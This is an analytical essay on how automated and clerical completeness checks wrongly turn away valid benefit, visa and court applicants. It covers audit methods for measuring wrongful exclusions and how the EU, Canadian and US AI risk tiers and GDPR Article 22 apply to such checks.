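In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) are sceptical of many uses of AI in law but think it is well suited to finding simple errors in documents. They ask whether a task has a clear correct answer and whether the software has all the information it needs to find it. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend fails on the second point because so much depends on future events. Checking for a missing page does well on both, so a court can test the tool properly before using it.

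Their main example is a simple model at the Social Security Administration that flags draft decisions likely to fail on appeal, for instance because the judge did not address one of the claimant's medical conditions. They also note that over 86% of American patent applications receive at least one initial rejection, so early warnings about common errors could save applicants and the patent office money. But they want such tools to make recommendations rather than binding decisions, with a thorough appeals process.

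The four court cases mostly support the paper's argument. A warning before submission could have alerted Jacobs's lawyers to the cover sheet, Castleton's to the fee and Carlson to the missing details, at almost no cost. A false warning would usually have been harmless, because the filer could have ignored it and submitted anyway. AI models have improved greatly since the paper was written in early 2024, but this part of its argument does not depend on how often the software is wrong.

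The cases fit less well with their description of error checking as "low-stakes". A filing shows whether the fee is missing, but the harm from rejecting it depends on the deadline, which the filing may not show. The same $75 omission a week earlier would have done Castleton very little harm. A court that tests its software only on whether it spots missing fees would not learn how much harm the rejections do.

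An appeals process is not enough either. Waukegan Hospitality had two routes to relief and used neither. Florida's rule gives better protection because it keeps the original filing date for anyone who sends a corrected document in time. The rule also applies whether a clerk or software put the document in the queue, so Palm Beach County's software, however accurate, cannot lawfully hold back a filing for a reason outside the rule's seven.

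The software's advice can also become binding in practice if busy clerks approve its recommended rejections without opening the documents. This is less likely when the software advises the filer and the clerk has to accept the document regardless.

The consortium ranks public-facing tools such as form fillers and intake screeners as moderate to high risk, partly because they can misinform people. A lawyer will probably recognise a false warning and carry on, but someone filing alone, who already doubts that she chose the right form, might close the page and never submit the form. The court would then have no record of a rejection.

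## How wrongful exclusions can be measured

American states already audit random samples of the cases they turn away in three benefit programmes, and a clerk could reread Tarrant County's returned filings in much the same way. The state audits cover decisions by staff and ordinary software, not AI, so their results give an idea of how often rejections are wrong without AI. An office could use the same method to audit an AI check.

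### Denied unemployment claims

American states run unemployment insurance under federal supervision and have to audit it through a programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, each state draws a random sample of denied claims every week, which adds up to at least 150 a year for each of three types of denial:

- monetary denials, because the worker earned too little or worked too few hours beforehand;
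- separation denials, because of how the job ended, for example through misconduct;
- nonseparation denials, for other reasons, such as not looking for work or failing to register with the employment service.

In an audit of a denied claim, an investigator rechecks the agency's records and tries to contact the claimant, former employers and others who might have relevant information, such as a doctor or a union. The audit can therefore uncover facts the agency did not have when it denied the claim.

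Many of these denials are merits decisions. The monetary ones come closest to a procedural check, because the agency mostly compares the wages that employers reported with a legal minimum. The national results for the year to June 2023 were as follows, with 95% margins of error:

| Type of denial | Number of denials | Improper | Improper and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 1,430,307 | 11.26% (±0.78) | 9.58% |
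| Separation | 1,406,929 | 11.05% (±0.65) | 9.36% |
| Nonseparation | 3,296,361 | 12.94% (±0.69) | 10.79% |

Together, these rates imply about 743,000 improper denials out of 6.1 million, or 12%. The figures count decisions, and one worker can receive several. The last column excludes denials that the agency corrected or an appeal reversed before the investigator finished. Agencies and appeals had corrected only about 16% of the improper denials by then. Some corrections will have come later, but an office that counted only its corrected errors would have found about one in six.

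The department has since published results for 2024 on its *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page, and *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states until November 2025 to finish the next round. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the previous ten years.

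Some states do much worse. In Georgia, 35% of monetary denials were improper, and incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of those errors. If an employer wrongly treats a worker as an independent contractor, her wages never reach the records. The agency then denies a valid claim even though the data match worked as designed.

In California, investigators found errors in 97% of monetary denials, but only 26% of the denials were improper. In most of the other cases, the agency had mishandled a required check of the worker's more recent earnings, but the worker did not qualify anyway. Counting every denial with an error as a wrongful exclusion would have overstated the harm nearly fourfold.

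Not every improper denial the audit finds is a wrongful exclusion, because investigators look only at the issue behind the denial. A worker denied for low wages might turn out to have earned enough but still be ineligible because she quit without good cause. The audit also misses anyone who gave up halfway through the application, because it samples only formal, documented denials.

Investigators also often fail to reach the claimant. They completed 43% to 57% of denied cases, depending on the type of denial, without interviewing the claimant, compared with 19% of paid cases. The U.S. Department of Labor thinks agency records, employers and other sources usually make up for the missing interviews. But in the audit of paid claims, investigators found errors in 25% of cases without an interview and 14% of cases with one. Part of that gap may exist because failing to answer can affect a claimant's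 eligibility. Even so, it is risky to assume that claimants who don't answer are like those who do.

State samples are also small. California's 26% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 18% and 33%.

Finally, the department estimates how many dollars states overpay but not how many dollars improper denials cost workers. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study that put this loss at over 3% of regular state benefits. If that rate still held, workers would have lost at least $800 million in the year to June 2023, when states overpaid about $3.9 billion. The pilot is too old to give an exact figure, but it suggests that the loss is substantial.

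### Food aid denials

SNAP, the food aid programme, has an audit of households that a state turns down or cuts off, which produces the Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER). CAPER was 44.5% in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. A late or unclear letter counts as an error even if the household was ineligible, so the rate is not the share of households wrongly refused. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, which is closer to that share.

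The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives an official national case and procedural error rate of 43.81% for 2024. State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. Georgia's figure doesn't show how many households the state wrongly refused, because one badly worded template letter could put an error in almost every file. The *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), gives more recent state-reported national rates of about 38% for 2025 and 36% for the part of 2026 that states had reported by August.

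The reviewers' task is narrower than in the unemployment audit. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, a reviewer checks whether the household's file supports the reason the state gave. If the file doesn't settle the matter, the reviewer may contact the household but doesn't have to.

If the file shows that an applicant missed her interview, the reviewer will normally accept the denial as correct, even if she was entitled to food aid. In Los Angeles County, where missed interviews accounted for a third of all outcomes, reviewers could therefore find few errors even if many eligible people went without aid. Reviewers also count a denial as invalid if the state gave the wrong reason, even if the household was ineligible on other grounds. The 17% could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of wrongful rejections.

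The rule also excuses one kind of data-match error. States use a federal system called SAVE to check applicants' immigration status. If a state denies food aid because SAVE returned wrong information, the reviewer leaves the error out of the count, provided that the state used SAVE properly and can show the response it received. This is fair for grading the state, but it means the CAPER doesn't show how many people were turned away because of a faulty database.

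States also have a stronger financial reason to watch their payment error rate than their wrongful denials. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6% or more could have to pay part of the benefits itself, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). The rate covers only households that received SNAP, so wrongly denying a household can't raise it. A state worried about its rate might therefore demand more documents. South Dakota shows that a trade-off between payment errors and wrongful denials isn't inevitable, since it also had the lowest payment error rate in 2025, at about 2.5%.

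### Medicaid denials

States review Medicaid denials in the two years between their payment audits, which happen every three years, but no error rate from these reviews is published. CMS (2020) requires each state to review at least 200 Medicaid cases and 200 Children's Health Insurance Program cases in which it denied or ended coverage. States draw these cases at random from the whole caseload because the payment audits include no equivalent review of denials.

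Reviewers in the Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control programme look for people whom the state wrongly refused or dropped. The state then sends the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) a report on each case and a plan to correct the errors. But the programme "does not generate an error rate" (CMS, *Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control Program*), so the reviews can't show how many of the people who lost Medicaid after the pandemic still qualified.

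The work is manageable. West Virginia reviewed 42 such Medicaid and children's insurance cases and 51 SNAP denials and closures in May 2026, according to its Office of Inspector General's *May 2026 Report* (2026). Whether this uncovers wrongful exclusions depends on what reviewers check. A reviewer who checked only whether parents had returned the form would have missed the household error of 2023, which came from fixed-rule software.

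### A worked audit of an automated check

An office with an AI completeness check can use the best parts of these audits. Suppose the check handled 100,000 applications last year and rejected 10,000 of them. The office randomly samples 400 of the rejections. Reviewers contact the applicants, ask for whatever was missing and decide each claim on its merits. They find that 32 were valid.

The wrong-rejection share is 32 divided by 400, or 8%. To see how far chance could have moved this figure, the office can use the standard formula for a 95% interval, where p is the share and n the number of cases sampled:

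p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.08 ± 0.027

This gives a range of about 5.3% to 10.7% for the share of rejections that were wrongful. If the office drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true share. For all 10,000 rejections, the best estimate is 800 wrongful exclusions, with a range of roughly 530 to 1,070.

A national agency with a million rejections would need about the same sample for the same precision, because the formula depends on the number of cases sampled, not the number rejected. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many sampled cases.

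To calculate the wrongful exclusion rate, the office also needs to know how many valid claims passed. If 95% of the 90,000 claims that passed were valid, that is 85,500. Adding the estimated 800 valid claims that were wrongly excluded gives a total of 86,300, so the wrongful exclusion rate is about 0.9%.

The wrongful exclusion rate is the better measure of the danger to someone with a valid claim, because it doesn't depend on how many invalid applications the office receives. If a fraud ring sends another 10,000 applications and the check rightly rejects them all, there are now 20,000 rejections, of which 800 are still wrong. The wrong-rejection share falls from 8% to 4%, although no valid applicant is better off, while the wrongful exclusion rate stays at 0.9%.

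The wrong-rejection share is better for deciding whether people should review the rejections. At 8%, a reviewer would find one valid claim for every 12 or 13 files, compared with one for every 25 at 4%.

The fraud example also shows why the office can't conclude that its 8% is better than the 12% in unemployment insurance, since the programme with the lower share might just attract more invalid claims. A fair comparison between an AI check and a clerk would give both the same files.

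### When a sample contains few errors or none

The standard formula for the margin of error is unreliable when errors are rare. In Arkansas, investigators sampled 150 nonseparation denials and estimated that 1.85% were improper, with a margin of 2.15 points. The interval therefore starts below zero, which is impossible for a share. If they had found no errors, the formula would have given an estimate of zero with no margin, even though 150 cases cannot prove that the state never makes a mistake.

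The rule of three is a simple way round this. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true share of errors could still be as high as about 3/n. With a true share of p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5%, the threshold for calling a clean sample unlikely, and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

If a check of 300 rejections finds no errors, the true share of wrongful exclusions could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 in 10,000 rejections. If a supplier reports that it checked 30 rejections and all were correct, the true share could be as high as about 10%.

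### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem when software searches millions of documents for the ones they must hand to the other side. They can see what the software found, but not what it missed. To estimate this they use an elusion test, which ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* describes as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The proportion of relevant documents in the sample estimates how many remain in the discard pile. (ACEDS is an association for specialists in electronic evidence.)

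Rejected applications are much like this discard pile, and the elusion rate corresponds to the wrong-rejection share. An opponent can also use the test to check the results without seeing how the software works, whereas the BOSCO request was for the source code itself. In an American patent case about portable neck fans, the two sides fought over missing emails. The law firm Sidley reports that they eventually agreed to an order requiring the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test.

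ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion test alone can overestimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. It recommends sampling the other piles too. For a procedural check, recall is the share of valid claims that get through, which is 100% minus the wrongful exclusion rate.

In the worked example, 95% of the 90,000 applications that passed were valid, so the office would make only a small error by assuming that all of them were. But if only half were valid, the office would estimate a wrongful exclusion rate of 0.9% when the true rate was 1.7%. The office therefore also needs a sample of the applications that passed, unless it already decides all of them on their merits.

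The comparison with documents has a limit. A lawyer can usually tell from a document whether it is relevant, but a reviewer can't tell from a file with no medical report whether the applicant is disabled. Reading only the file, as SNAP reviewers often do, will only confirm that the report is missing, so someone has to ask the applicant.

### Selective labels and random referral

An office usually learns whether a claim was valid only if the claim passed the procedural check. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

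Testing a new check only on claims that passed the old one can make it look much better than it is. An office might test its new AI system on 5,000 old claims that had passed the old check and been decided by officials on their merits, and find that the system would have wrongly stopped almost none of them. But if the old check stopped everyone whose surname had two spellings, the test contains no such people, and the new system could reject every one of them without lowering its score. Training the system on the old rejections as correct answers would be even worse, because it would then score well for repeating the old mistakes.

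Random referral avoids this. Before any rejection letter goes out, a program picks 4% of the would-be rejections at random and sends them to a caseworker. In the worked example, that is 400 a year, or about eight a week. The caseworker contacts the applicant, asks for anything missing and decides the claim. Where possible, she should not know that the automated check had marked the claim for rejection, because she might defer to it.

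This has two advantages over auditing rejections months later. The applicant still expects to hear from the office, so she should be easier to reach than many of the people in the unemployment audit. If her claim is valid, she also gets the benefit on time.

The lottery leaves nobody worse off than if the office had rejected everyone, though it may seem unfair that 4% of applicants get this help by luck. What the office learns can also help the other 96% if it acts on the results. An office with a pass-only check doesn't need the lottery, because a person already reviews every failed case. It only has to record the reviewers' decisions.

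### Test applications with known answers

An office can also write its own test applications, so that it knows in advance which ones are valid. It might take one valid disability claim and make several versions: one with a crooked photograph of the medical report, one with the form and report in a single file, and one with an accent missing from the surname. If the check rejects only the last version, the office knows that the missing accent caused the wrongful rejection.

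Test applications involve no one's private data, and the office can rerun them whenever the supplier updates the software. The office can also use them to check its staff. If it adds some wrongly flagged test applications to a clerk's queue and she approves all the rejections, she is probably not opening the files.

Like BOSCO's test cases, these tests cover only the problems somebody thought of, and they can't produce a wrongful exclusion rate for real applicants. A test might show that a check fails on every surname with two spellings, but it wouldn't show how many applicants a year have such a surname.

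*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) used known answers to test eight language models on intake for free legal aid, where staff work out whether an applicant qualifies for help. Intake takes time because the criteria are open to interpretation and often change as grants start and end. The system in the paper combines fixed rules with a language model to recommend whether an applicant is eligible. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.82.

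F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of accepted applicants who are really eligible, and recall is the share of eligible applicants whom the model accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If "eligible" is the positive class, a model with 70% precision and 99% recall has an F1 score of 0.82 and wrongly refuses 1% of eligible people. A model with 99% precision and 70% recall has the same score but wrongly refuses 30%. An eligible tenant who needs a lawyer to fight an eviction is far more likely to be turned away by the second model.

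Steenhuis and Westermann also describe their best result as "minimizing false negatives", which suggests that the model is closer to the first case. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better, but the arithmetic applies to any model. An office that wants to buy one should therefore ask for the rate of false refusals as well as the F1 score.

### People who never refile

A wrongful exclusion matters more if the person never gets the benefit. Suppose the office's records show that, of the 32 applicants with valid claims in the worked example, 19 later refiled and succeeded and 13 did not. Thirteen out of 400 is 3.25%, which suggests that about 325 of the 10,000 rejected applicants had valid claims and never got the benefit. Because this estimate rests on so few cases, the range is wide, from about 150 to 500. The office can narrow it by using its own records to count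 everyone who later succeeded and having the reviewers check cases only from the rest.

Reviewers should ask the people who never refiled whether they understood the letter, why they stopped and what they lost. Some will have moved or changed their phone number, and the hardest to find may have lost the most.

The audit should also report the cases that reviewers could not settle. If they could not determine whether 60 of the 400 claims were valid, the 32 known errors are a minimum. The wrong-rejection share would be 8% if all 60 rejections were right and 23% if all were wrong. That range is much wider than the sampling margin of 2.7 points, and drawing more cases would not narrow it, so the office would do better to spend its money on finding the 60 claimants.

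### Differences between groups

An average of 8% can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 rejected applicants had filled in the form in a second language. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 of them, with a margin of more than 8 points. The office could instead sample 400 from each group and find something like this:

| Applicants | Rejections | Wrong-rejection share | Wrongful exclusions | Valid claims | Wrongful exclusion rate |
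|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 9,000 | 6% | 540 | 81,300 | 0.7% |
| Second language | 1,000 | 26% | 260 | 5,000 | 5.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 86,300 | 0.9% |

In these invented figures, a valid applicant who uses a second language is nearly eight times as likely to be turned away as one who doesn't. The office has to weight the groups by their true size when it calculates the total. A simple average of 6% and 26% would give 16%, twice the real share.

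The office can easily record which language an applicant used, but it may not know her ethnicity or whether she has a disability. Reviewers can ask the people in the sample about both and let them decline to answer. To calculate a wrongful exclusion rate for each group, the office would need the same information about a sample of the people who passed.

### Costs, privacy and disagreements

Reviewing 400 cases at two hours each would take 800 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. That is 29 seconds per application when spread across 100,000 applications. The two-hour figure is an assumption, and cases that need a new medical report would take longer.

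A cheaper audit may find fewer errors. In 1991 the U.S. Department of Labor tested phone interviews in four states for its audit of paid unemployment claims. They cost about half as much as in-person interviews. In one state the two methods found almost the same rate of overpayment, but in the other three the phone estimate was only 60% of the in-person estimate. An office might reasonably use the phone for most cases and interview a smaller number in person to find out what the calls miss.

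The reviewers need sensitive information about people's health and income. The office can limit the privacy risk by keeping names within the audit team and publishing only totals, leaving out groups so small that readers might recognise someone. It should also promise not to use the answers to investigate applicants for fraud, because people who fear that a call about an old claim is a trap are unlikely to respond honestly, if at all.

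Reviewers also make mistakes, and these distort the estimate most when few rejections are wrong. If only 1% of rejections are wrong, the sample of 400 would contain about 4 wrongful ones. If reviewers then mistakenly label 3% of the other 396 as valid claims, they would count about 12 correct rejections as wrong and report a share of 4%. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first marks as wrongly rejected, and some of those marked as correctly rejected.

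Some disagreements are about what counts as an error. When USCIS returned a form because the box for a middle name was blank, its staff had followed the rule, but the applicant may still have had a valid asylum claim. Reviewers can therefore assess separately whether the check applied its rule correctly and whether the person was entitled to what she asked for. If most errors come from misapplying the rule, the office needs better software or better-trained clerks, but if the check keeps rejecting entitled people while applying its rule correctly, the office needs a different rule.

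### People who never apply

If a harder form kept 5,000 entitled people from applying to the office in the worked example, no sample of rejections would include them, and the wrongful exclusion rate would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. The office might see the drop in applications as a saving.

Other data can reveal some of these people. Website records show at which question people abandon an online form, but not whether those people were eligible. Tax and benefit registers can identify households that seem to qualify but receive nothing, and the office can call a sample of them to ask why.

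An office can also introduce a new check in some branches before others, then compare how many people apply for and receive the benefit in branches with and without the check. The study of Social Security office closings made a similar comparison using closings that had already happened.

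## What the cases share and where they differ

Clerks or ordinary software ran all six checks in this table. None used AI, so none would have had a tier under the EU or US rules. The last three columns show how the rules would probably classify an AI system that did the same task for a public body they cover. A question mark means the classification is uncertain. Every Canadian level has one because the level depends on how the department fills in its questionnaire.

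| Check | Who or what ran it | Number affected | Were people told? | Could the harm be reversed? | Who found the error | EU | Canada | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid renewal by household | fixed-rule software | nearly 500,000 people | only that a form was missing | mostly, since states restored coverage | federal officials | high-risk | II? | high-impact |
| Wage-record check for unemployment benefit, Georgia | staff and ordinary software | 35% of these denials | yes, by a formal denial | yes, by appeal or correction | a compulsory audit | high-risk | II? | high-impact |
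| BOSCO electricity discount | fixed-rule software | unknown | of the refusal, without reasons | yes, if they guessed what was wrong | a non-profit | high-risk | II? | high-impact? |
| US blank-field rule | clerks | about 60,500 forms | yes, with a reason | partly, after a lawsuit | applicants' lawyers | exempt? | I or II? | high-impact |
| UK residence check | ordinary software | unknown | yes, at once | usually, by sending documents | immigration lawyers and the Home Office | high-risk? | I or II? | unclear |
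| Court filing checks | clerks | unknown | yes, sometimes days later | often not, once a deadline had passed | the filers | not high-risk? | I or II? | unclear |

BOSCO's place in the EU column is based on the European Commission's draft guidelines, which include help with access to energy among the essential public benefits.

### Distance from the merits decision

Three of the six cases would clearly be high-risk under the EU's tiers, because they use a data match to decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit. The tiers therefore do not underrate every procedural check. It is doubtful whether the blank-field rule and the court filing checks would be high-risk, since they can stop a claim before anyone considers entitlement. They also caused some of the harm that was hardest to reverse.

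This happens because the exemption depends on how close a task is to the merits decision. Under the European Commission's approach, a task's role and its "proximity to the final human decision" determine whether it is preparatory. The American "principal basis" test is similar, although it also covers actions that stop short of a decision.

An early check gives less cause to worry about wrongful admissions than one close to the final decision, but no less cause to worry about wrongful exclusions. If a completeness check lets an invalid claim through, the official who decides the merits can still refuse it. But if the check stops a valid claim, the claim never reaches a later step where the mistake could be corrected.

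Early checks also handle more people. A rough measure of the lasting harm is:

people who never get their due = valid claims × wrongful exclusion rate × share who never recover

Suppose a visa office runs 200,000 valid applications through a completeness check, which wrongly stops 0.5% of them, or 1,000. If 30% of those applicants never recover, 300 people lose out. The office also has an AI tool that assesses suspicious documents. It sees only 4,000 valid applications and causes officials to refuse 5% of them, or 200, and half of those applicants never recover. That makes 100 people. The completeness check has a tenth of the error rate and does three times the damage, yet it is the one that could be exempt. (All these figures are invented, and the size of each person's loss would matter too.)

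Elsewhere, the Commission gives "severe, and sometimes irreversible harm" as a reason for listing AI that helps examine asylum and visa applications as high-risk. The list also includes AI that helps officials examine complaints about the procedural fairness of those decisions. An AI system that handled a complaint about a wrongly returned visa form might therefore be high-risk even though the system that returned the form was exempt.

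Canada's questionnaire covers reversibility directly, but a check can get the maximum score for impact and still stay in Level II. The directive associates that level with effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term, and the effects of missing an asylum deadline don't fit that description.

A regulator can defend closeness on practical grounds. A company has to classify its product before selling it, when it knows what task the product performs but can't know how many claims a future buyer will process or how strict that buyer's deadlines will be. This is a fair point about volume, but the company also knows whether its product can reject a claim. The European Commission points out that, under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. A supplier that sells a completeness checker to consulates can find out what happens to people whose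 applications are returned.

A test based on consequences would also require value judgements. Someone would have to decide whether a thousand lost electricity discounts are worse than one lost asylum claim. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that adding up and weighing risks to people's rights always involves such judgements. They were writing about the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the same problem applies to any tier system.

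### The case for a low tier

Most procedural tools probably do little harm. A program that files scanned pages or finds duplicate attachments will rarely cause anyone to lose a benefit. The table can't show how common failures are, because it includes only checks whose failures somebody noticed.

The high-risk tier is also meant to be small. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market belong in it. Orwat and colleagues explain that regulators sort systems by risk partly to save resources. If a regulator can examine 50 systems a year, adding 1,000 file sorters to its list makes it less likely to examine the one that is turning people away.

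This is a convincing argument against moving every procedural tool into the high tier, but it does not show that any particular tool is harmless.

High-risk duties can also cause wrongful exclusions by delaying useful tools. Between 2023 and 2024, better automatic renewal, which did not need AI, spared about a quarter of Medicaid enrollees from having to fill out a form. Suppose 4% of them would otherwise have wrongly lost their coverage. In a state with a million renewals a year, delaying the improvement by a year would then cause 10,000 people to lose their insurance.

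The European Commission classes AI that grants essential benefits as high-risk, even if the AI acts only when it finds a claimant eligible, and notes that a benefit granted by mistake can later be taken away. Under the EU's rules, a system that can only approve benefit claims would therefore carry heavier duties than an exempt system that sends forms back. If the aim is to reduce wrongful exclusions, the system that sends forms back should carry the heavier duties.

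The European Union's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has already reduced some of the expense by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized firms and some slightly larger ones. But safeguards also accumulate. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how an American agency took three years to change one number in its air-quality rules, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Caputo complains that each layer of procedure makes particular decisions easier to review but the system as a whole harder to understand and use.

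Clerks make mistakes too, and an office that avoids AI because of the regulation may keep a worse check. This is a strong argument if the AI makes fewer errors, but the comparison also depends on whether a second attempt can succeed. USCIS rejected Akhilesh Vangala's petition in May 2020 and accepted the same petition in July. Suppose clerks wrongly reject 5% of valid claims, and each attempt is independent. Someone with a valid claim who tries twice then has a 0.25% chance of failing both times. If software wrongly rejects only 2% but repeats the same mistake every time, 2% of these people still fail after two attempts, eight times as many as with clerks.

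Like Spain's Supreme Court in the BOSCO case, Orwat and colleagues raise the concern that one small error in an automated system can affect a great many people. But uniform errors are also easier to repair. Once CMS knew about the household error, it could tell every state what to look for. Finding the people harmed would be much harder if a hundred clerks had each made different errors.

None of the cases in the table involve AI, so they can't show how often an AI check would misread a document. They are better evidence about the tasks, because a returned form does the same damage whether a clerk or an AI system returns it. This makes them relevant to the EU's exemption, which also sorts systems by task. But if clerks and simple programs can do this much harm, a law that covers only AI will miss much of it.

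The EU's rule on combined systems may already cover some of these checks. This protection will matter more as offices give AI agents longer tasks, but tools that can be separated from the larger system can fall outside it. The same completeness checker could therefore be high-risk inside an AI assistant that examines visa applications and exempt as a stand-alone product, even though the effect on an applicant whose form is returned is the same.

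### Whether other law reaches a returned form

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies whether or not the software is AI, so it could cover a program like BOSCO.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this article broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted the data, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It warned that treating the score as merely preparatory would leave a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score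 and the lender would be unable to.

That reasoning is hard to reconcile with an exemption for preparatory tasks. An AI system could be exempt under the AI Act because it only prepares a decision, and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. Both laws apply, so the exemption would not protect the office from a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Whether Article 22 reaches a returned form depends on three conditions:

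- **There must be a decision.** The CJEU reads this word broadly enough to include measures that significantly affect someone, so an office couldn't escape just by calling the return an administrative step.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** An automatic return meets this condition easily. If a clerk sends the form back, the answer probably depends on how closely she follows the software.
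- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** Losing a filing date and with it a claim to asylum would surely count, but a form that the applicant corrects the next day probably would not.

On the second condition, Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the SCHUFA ruling relied on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If an AI check flags 1,000 forms and the clerk returns 990, the flag looks like the real decision, but it probably isn't if she opens every file and returns 600. The court set no percentage, but an office could calculate from its records what share of flagged forms it returns.

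Two differences make it uncertain whether the ruling extends to returned forms. SCHUFA's scores were profiling, unlike a search for a missing signature. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that it covers more than profiling, but the court did not have to decide that. The court was also worried about a gap between two organisations, whereas a benefits office usually runs the check and returns the form itself, so it can explain both.

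Even where Article 22 applies, a law can authorise the automated decision if it includes suitable safeguards. These must include measures to minimise errors and at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. An applicant who thinks she filled in the form badly is unlikely to use any of these rights. The CJEU said that the prohibition holds even if nobody invokes it, which helps people who don't know that software rejected them, though a regulator still has to find out about the decision.

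A duty to give reasons is easier to apply, but it usually covers only decisions. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions, while national offices mostly follow national law. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give prompt notice, normally with a brief explanation, when they deny a written application, but returning a form may not count as a denial.

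Accurate reasons can also hide the error, as they did in the Medicaid notices. But the blank-field rejections gave specific reasons, so lawyers could see a pattern in them. That was much harder with BOSCO's unexplained refusals.

The US Constitution gives more protection to people who already receive a benefit than to people applying for one. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could end someone's welfare payments. It has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same kind of protected interest, although many lower courts have said they can. Due process therefore protects a person renewing Medicaid more firmly than a new applicant whose form the office sends back unread.

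When due process does apply, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss along with the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government, under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The risk is hard to judge without good figures. In *Mathews*, which concerned disability benefits, the parties put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. A court would often have no such figures for returned forms.

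### Whether a high tier would have caught the errors

The duties that apply to high-risk systems might have caught the Medicaid and BOSCO errors. A tester who ran the Medicaid software on a parent and child with different income limits would have seen the child lose coverage. BOSCO had test cases, but a faulty program can pass all its tests if the expected answers are also wrong, so someone who knew the law would have had to write those answers. An AI system doing either job would already be in the EU's high-risk tier, so reclassifying it would add nothing.

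The blank-field rule is a different problem, because software that applied it perfectly would have passed an accuracy test. The EU's accuracy requirement doesn't clearly require anyone to check what happens to people with valid claims.

A high tier would also bring human oversight. Its main weakness is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of this tendency, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough. In the psychological research they review, the causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, complicated tasks and how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen, but the office decides how many files each clerk must process.

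Oversight is also hard to enforce. One mistaken approval seldom proves automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of approvals. If a clerk confirms 400 returned forms in ten minutes, she has spent an average of a second and a half on each. An office can make that calculation only if it keeps logs, and an exempt provider doesn't have to build logging into its system.

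Laux and Ruschemeier identify a further gap in the exemption. A provider can argue that its system only supports a human decision, but the person may follow the system's output anyway, and the rules on automation bias apply only to systems already classed as high-risk.

Warnings about automation bias could make clerks distrust the software too much. In many settings this is as dangerous as trusting it too much, but in a completeness check it usually does less harm, because a clerk who wrongly overrides a flag sends an incomplete file to an official who can ask for the missing page.

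### Four remedies and what they cost

Reclassification is the most direct remedy. Amnesty International and its allies effectively asked for it in 2023 by calling for a return to the 2021 wording. That wording would put file sorters in the high tier along with checks that can end a claim. The European Commission could make a narrower change without a new law, removing the exemption only from systems that can delay or prevent a decision on the merits. Suppliers and the offices that pay them would bear most of the cost, and the change would not cover clerks or fixed rules.

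A ban on automated rejection would let software pass applications but leave every rejection to a person. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan favour this for error-checking tools in law, and Scott Kupor's guidance for federal hiring comes close to it. If an office rejects 10,000 applications a year and a clerk spends ten minutes on each, the ban would require about 1,700 hours of work a year, or roughly one full-time job. The software could still warn applicants immediately. But the clerk might approve the software's rejections without reviewing them, so the ban needs time stamps or planted test cases to check that the reviews take place.

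Giving clear notice and preserving the original filing date makes the errors that still occur less harmful. Florida's Supreme Court has adopted this approach for court filings, and Illinois has a version that requires a motion. For benefits, the main cost is back payment. If 840 people refile successfully after two months and the benefit is worth $200 a month, the office owes them $336,000, which they should have received anyway. In court, the other side has to wait longer to be sure that a deadline has passed. People might also submit nearly blank forms to secure an early filing date, which an office could prevent by requiring a name, a signature and a short statement of the claim.

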